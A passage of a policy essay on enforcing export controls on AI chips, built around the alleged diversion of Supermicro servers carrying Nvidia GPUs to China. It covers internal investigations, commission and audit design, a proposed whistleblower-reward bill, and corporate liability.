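Matching records could expose companies' trade secrets. An assembler may not want Nvidia to know all its customers, since Nvidia could sell to them through someone else. Most data-centre operators in Malaysia have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Tan recommends a secure and confidential way of reporting to the authorities. A neutral body could hold each company's list of serial numbers and disclose only whether two entries match. It would not need to see prices. However, its staff could become targets for bribes.

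Tan also points out that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power in their buildings. Sharing records won't help identify those users if nobody records who they are. Operators can at least report how much equipment came in, how much left and how much electricity it used.

Jurisdiction is the hardest problem, because a US agency cannot order a Malaysian bank or a Chinese customs office to open its files. Even friendly governments control different goods. The Next Web reports that advanced AI chips are missing from the EU's common control list because Russia blocked agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates such lists. American officials can require disclosure as a condition of a licence, but this binds the buyer and not everyone the buyer deals with.

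Malaysia has more direct powers over what leaves its territory. It already requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, according to WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). Johari has said that US authorities can ask his government to confirm what they need to know, but his ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers when he answered questions after the US rule took effect. The government expects to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, so for now it could often confirm very little.

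The clerical cost looks small. If comparing the records for a $50 million order takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it adds 0.008 per cent to the price. Delay costs more, because servers worth $50 million lose about $27,000 a day if their value falls evenly to zero over five years. A two-day hold therefore costs the buyer around $55,000. If 28 legitimate orders are held each year, the delays cost about $1.5 million in total, on sales of $50 billion.

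Diversion can also delay deliveries to honest customers. UDN reports that, according to prosecutors in Keelung, the alleged scheme led the authorities to put the companies' exports on a compulsory inspection list, which caused late deliveries and penalty payments.

Owners who want to sell old servers have a stronger complaint, because a wrong entry could scare buyers away. A registry would need a quick way to correct mistakes, using evidence from someone other than the owner. A clean history might raise the resale price, as it can for a used car. But if registration is slow or applies only to American chips, some buyers will choose a competitor's chips or trade unregistered ones privately, and the registry will miss the servers that most need tracking.

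## Reporting, investigating and punishing insider falsification

Prosecutors in Keelung say that Wang, a Supermicro sales manager, worked out from an ordinary stock query that a colleague was selling servers to China, and used the discovery to demand a share. A company that wants employees to report such discoveries has to give them enough incentive to do so. It also has to decide in advance who will handle the reports, because the suspect may be one of its founders.

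### What to do when a record looks false

Suppose a compliance officer compares photographs from two audits and sees the same dent on devices recorded under two different serial numbers. She doesn't yet know whether there is an innocent explanation or, if not, who is responsible.

Before anyone connected with the order learns of her suspicion, she should copy the order file and its edit history, the auditor's original photographs, and the emails and work phones of everyone who approved the sale. She should also ask the site for its camera recordings, since many systems overwrite them within weeks. A senior suspect may be able to have an account deleted or a phone reset, so the instruction to preserve evidence should come from the board's audit committee or its lawyers.

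Investigators need whole conversations, because single messages can mislead. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a text that Liaw allegedly sent to an executive at Company-1 after Washington announced new export restrictions in January 2025: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Honest sellers probably hurried their orders too, but the text looks more suspicious beside one from March, in which the executive allegedly sent Liaw an article about chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally". Liaw denies the charges. The company may also be unable to obtain some conversations, because it generally cannot copy an employee's personal phone without the employee's consent.

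Next she should stop all shipments to the customer. At the pace prosecutors allege for the spring of 2025, each week's delay would have let another $170 million of servers leave. The copying comes first because a hold warns the suspect. Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on Company-1's orders, and Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get them removed. Holds would be harder to remove if only the audit committee could lift them. The committee should review each hold every few days, because the customer may be honest.

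The sales team should then hand over the account. The account manager can often explain a discrepancy within the hour, but if he is involved, asking him will reveal exactly what she has found. Investigators can interview him once they have copied his records. Removing him from the account need not imply guilt. In the Taiwan case, Supermicro suspended employees pending the outcome, according to *Supermicro* (Chen, 2026). Suspending a founder is harder for colleagues who have worked with him for 30 years, so the independent directors should have the power to do it.

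Those directors should also hire the outside investigators and decide what they examine. At Supermicro, the chief compliance officer reports to the general counsel, who reports to Charles Liang, the chief executive (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). A complaint about another founder that followed this route would reach Liang, who is also a founder, in two steps.

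The directors should tell the authorities as soon as they have good evidence that servers are missing. Officials can get bank records and search warrants, which private investigators cannot. An implicated executive would have reason to wait for the investigators' full report. By reporting early, the company gives up control of the timing and may hand over evidence against itself, but it earns the most credit if the government didn't already know. Supermicro says it learned of the New York indictment on 19 March 2026, the day of the arrests, when it could still cooperate but was too late to be the first to report the scheme.

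### Supermicro's two inquiries

On 7 April 2026, Supermicro announced an inquiry by two independent directors. Its board had already investigated exports in 2024, while the alleged scheme was under way. That investigation came after the audit firm Ernst & Young (EY) resigned, saying it could no longer rely on management.

| | 2024 inquiry | 2026 inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Susie Giordano, then the newest director | Scott Angel, lead independent director, and Tally Liu, audit committee chair |
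| Outside advisers | Cooley and Secretariat Advisors | Munger, Tolles & Olson and AlixPartners |
| Exports examined | 11 transactions | The transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection of other customers" |
| Published scale | Over nine million documents and 68 interviews | None |
| Main finding | No evidence that anyone at the company tried to get round export controls | No evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme |

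The document and interview counts come from Tech Monitor, and *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) provides most of the other details of the 2024 inquiry. EY had pointed out the 11 transactions. Reviewing nine million documents is of little help if the investigators are looking at the wrong customers, and it is unclear whether any of the transactions involved Company-1, which was already Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer that fiscal year, with $99.7 million of purchases.

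Supermicro (2026) published the second inquiry's findings on 20 August in a statement about a page long. The investigators found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion by the company. They also did not find that the company had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations".

These findings are compatible with everything in the indictment, because Liaw was no longer a manager and prosecutors allege an indirect sale through a buyer that posed as the end user. They are also compatible with Reuters' *Super Micro begins independent probe after criminal case against co-founder, others*, which cites procurement data showing that four Chinese universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips. The universities could have bought them from resellers.

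Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that Supermicro dismissed an unspecified number of employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. It dismissed nobody from the compliance department and said compliance staff had acted in good faith. This is hard to reconcile with two of the allegations that Gerut reports. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who was a Supermicro employee, to conduct an audit in late 2024. During the August 2025 audit, which counted 2,107 units in three warehouses, a Supermicro compliance worker was allegedly off site, being entertained at Company-1's expense. The auditor may have belonged to another department, and the investigators may have judged the compliance worker careless rather than dishonest, but Supermicro has not explained the discrepancy.

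Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, criticises how little the company disclosed. The company's statement did not mention the grand jury subpoena or the events in Taiwan, where authorities had detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July. Bernstein analyst Mark Newman summarised the statement as "nothing to see here". Four days later, prosecutors in Keelung charged two of the company's sales managers.

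The directors' independence is also open to question. Angel joined the board in March 2025, the month before prosecutors say the largest known shipments began, and Liu had been on it since 2019, so both were examining a failure that happened partly while they were directors. A former judge or an outside lawyer with no seat on the board would not have had this conflict, but would have needed longer to learn the business. However, Brian Burke, a litigator who has led hundreds of internal investigations, told Gerut that Angel's 37 years at the accounting firm Deloitte, including two decades in Silicon Valley, made him a "textbook" choice, and that he carried no "baggage" from the company's earlier troubles.

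Publishing little before a trial can be reasonable. Burke points out that the company could lose the legal confidentiality of its interviews just by letting its financial auditor sit in on them. Investors and prosecutors could then demand the transcripts, and employees might say less. But Supermicro could have published how many customers were examined and how they were chosen without revealing what anyone said.

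The board says it adopted the investigators' recommendations in full, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot check that claim. Several recommendations from Giordano's 2024 inquiry are public. They include appointing a general counsel, a chief compliance officer and a chief accounting officer, and immediately replacing the chief financial officer, David Weigand, who was still in the job 20 months later.

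### The Iran case and Nvidia's criticism

Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. According to Gerut, the company had shipped servers and parts through a Dubai distributor six times between September 2001 and March 2003. The Commerce Department concluded that a senior sales director at the company was aware of the embargo, or should have been. Nobody charged Liaw or the other founders.

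Supermicro paid $150,000 to the Justice Department, $125,400 to the Commerce Department and $179,327 to the Treasury, which noted that the company had not disclosed the violation voluntarily. The total, $454,727, is less than one B300 server now costs in the United States. Prosecutors called the fines sufficient to deter other companies. They may have been proportionate to the sales at the time, but a penalty of that size would not deter anyone from an order worth $500 million.

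In May 2026, Jensen Huang publicly urged Supermicro to improve its compliance and told reporters, "We insist our partners are compliant," Tom's Hardware reported in *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, recent smuggling cases raised "serious questions" about Nvidia's practices too.

Nvidia's board then had to investigate Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after disclosing personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that five days later the board announced a committee to oversee export compliance and said it did not intend to bring him back. However, The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* still described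 him as chief executive in December. While the inquiry was running, the directors came under pressure from Huang's supporters, who circulated a petition, and from an investor who warned against rushing to judgment. Huang has said that Nvidia complied with export law and never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

### Commission, rotation and reporting lines

A seller can pay commission only after an independent audit has found the servers in place. To see how much this helps, return to the example of Lin's reported $63,000 bonus, with no bribe. If the company pays at once, the penalty has to be at least the commission divided by the chance of discovery. If it holds the money back, he also loses the commission when the audit finds the servers missing:

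**penalty needed = commission × (1 − chance of discovery) ÷ chance of discovery**

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if commission is paid at once | Penalty needed if commission is held back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $630,000 | $567,000 |
| 50% | $126,000 | $63,000 |
| 90% | $70,000 | $7,000 |

Withholding the commission lowers the necessary penalty by exactly the amount of the commission. This makes a large difference when audits are good but very little when they are poor. It also does not remove the incentive created by a bribe from the buyer.

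The delay makes the salesperson want the audit to succeed, so he should have no say in who carries it out or when. Honest staff will also complain, with some reason, if their pay depends on a customer's electrician finishing on time. A company could pay part of the commission on delivery or raise the rate to make up for the wait. A simpler solution is to pay a fixed salary to anyone who inspects a site or approves a file.

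Rotating reviewers makes a corrupt one less useful to a buyer. If a company assigns orders at random among five reviewers, one of whom is corrupt, the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of getting that reviewer on any order, and only a 0.8 per cent chance of getting him on three orders in a row. A new reviewer may also notice problems in her predecessor's file. But she knows the customer less well, and rotation doesn't help if the corrupt insider decides who reviews each order.

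Employees also need a way to report a colleague without going through that colleague's department. Reports about export orders should go to the audit committee and an outside law firm at the same time, so that neither can suppress them. In the fraud examiners' survey, tips exposed far more frauds than audits did. Many people could have reported the alleged staging at Company-1. Sun allegedly said that it would need about 100 people, with forklift operators and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

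### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Most of those 100 people did not work for Supermicro and had no reason to call its hotline, but a government reward could give them a reason to report. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the Commerce Department would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines it collects because of their information. Foreigners could qualify. Informants could report anonymously, but the department could require their names before paying, and they would have to make a statement under penalty of perjury to receive an award.

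The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, to open an investigation. It could bar people who repeatedly send in reports that are not credible.

A fine of $50 million would earn an informant between $5 million and $15 million, which could compete with even the worst-case bribe of $10.6 million in the Keelung example. But the award is a share of the money collected, and a trading company whose owner has fled may never pay. The programme is meant to reward information that leads to fines or the forfeiture of property, but its provisions on awards mention only fines. An informant who led officials to a warehouse of smuggled servers might therefore get nothing if the officials seized the servers but could not collect a fine.

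People who learn of a violation through compliance or internal audit work generally could not receive an award. This restriction makes some sense, because their company already pays them to find problems and a large award might tempt them to let a violation grow. They could still receive one if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm. Otherwise, to qualify, they would have to report internally and wait 120 days. The first 66 servers in the Keelung case allegedly left Taiwan in less than half that time. An auditor could report to the government immediately, but might have to give up the award.

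An employee who suffered retaliation could sue to get her job back, with double back pay and legal costs. The bill bans retaliation for reports to an employer, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Secretary, so an employee who had told only her employer might not qualify. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court read a similar definition in the securities laws to exclude such employees. Congress could fix this by adding a few words. It should also say whether the protection covers employees abroad, where many installation records originate.

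The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). It was still pending in the House in June. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists three chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but this bill is not among them. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

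whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) argues that rewards have worked in other fields. The site belongs to a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the bill, but there is evidence on its side. The SEC has run a programme with the same percentages since 2011. In fiscal 2023 it received more than 18,000 tips and paid nearly $600 million to 68 people, almost half of it in a single award of $279 million. These payments show that some tips led to large fines. They do not show how many informants would have come forward without a reward, and most people who sent in a tip received nothing. The SEC also deals mainly with companies and financiers it can make pay, which is less true of smugglers.

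### What insiders risk

An insider faces very different penalties in the two countries.

| | Keelung case | New York case |
|---|---|---|
| Main charges | Breach of trust and forgery | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States |
| Longest prison term | Five years, sought for four defendants | 20 years on the first count, five on each of the others |
| Main victim of the alleged offence | The employer | The US government |

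Breach of trust fits export enforcement poorly because the charge depends on the employee having betrayed his company. If his employer quietly approved of a diversion, he could argue that he had betrayed nobody. This makes Nvidia's defence of its manager unusually important, because the company he allegedly betrayed disputes that he knew of the scheme. Taiwan's plan to add AI servers to its export control list would let prosecutors bring charges over the export itself.

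A long maximum sentence deters only people who expect to face a court. Supermicro's Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty in October, so the American maximum has so far only limited where he can travel. A shorter sentence may deter an insider more if the court can reach him.

### When the company is liable

In the United States, a company is criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A sales manager who sells servers illegally can meet both conditions, because selling servers is his job and the company receives the revenue. A written policy against what he did is not a complete defence. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro of a crime, though they say the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Prosecutors can choose whom to charge, and they also say the defendants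 deceived the company's compliance team.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose civil fines under strict liability, meaning it doesn't have to prove that a company knew about a violation. The maximum fine is generally twice the value of the transaction. In Taiwan, a company faces criminal punishment only where a specific law provides for it, and the ordinary offences of breach of trust and forgery apply to individuals, not companies.

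Under penalty guidelines that the bureau revised in September 2024, voluntary disclosure roughly halves the starting point for a civil fine. For 20 servers worth $10 million, the starting point falls from as much as $10 million to $5 million in an ordinary case, and from $20 million to $10 million in an egregious one. Under the Justice Department's more generous 2024 policy for national-security crimes, a company that discloses, cooperates and fixes the problem can normally expect to avoid both prosecution and a fine, though it has to give up its profits from the violation. Prosecutors can refuse these terms if senior managers took part or the company has a history of violations. The offer is therefore least certain when the suspect is a founder, whose colleagues are also the most tempted to keep quiet.

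### Does strict liability discourage looking?

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that strict liability can discourage companies from monitoring their employees, because each violation they uncover makes punishment more likely. Suppose a company would pay a $10 million fine if the government discovered a diversion, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that. Its expected fine is $1 million. If it investigates, finds the diversion and discloses it for a 50 per cent discount, it will pay $5 million. On these figures it is cheaper not to look. Disclosure pays only when:

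**discount for disclosure ≥ 1 − chance that the government finds out anyway**

If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the penalty discount for disclosure has to be at least 90 per cent, but a 50 per cent discount is enough if the chance is 50 per cent. Whistleblower rewards could therefore make companies more willing to disclose, because a director who knows that any of 100 warehouse workers could report the scheme will expect the government to hear of it.

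The calculation leaves out some reasons for a company to investigate. A company that finds a corrupt manager can stop his next diversion and may keep its access to Nvidia's chips. But those benefits may not be enough for a company that earns the full price on every diverted server.

If companies were liable only for falsification they knew about, rather than strictly liable, managers would have an even stronger reason not to ask questions, because an honest audit could give them the knowledge that makes the company liable. American law partly deals with this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove against a company that merely kept its audit budget small.

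Regulators would do better to keep strict liability and give a much larger discount to companies that find a diversion through their own audits and report it promptly. They could set a separate fine for skipping a required audit, whether or not any servers are missing, so that a company would save nothing by not looking. The discount should not depend on whether the culprit was senior, provided that the directors reported him and he had no part in their decision. Some companies would receive light penalties after a serious failure, and competitors who had spent more on prevention could fairly object. Regulators could partly answer that objection by making the company give up all its profit on the diverted servers.
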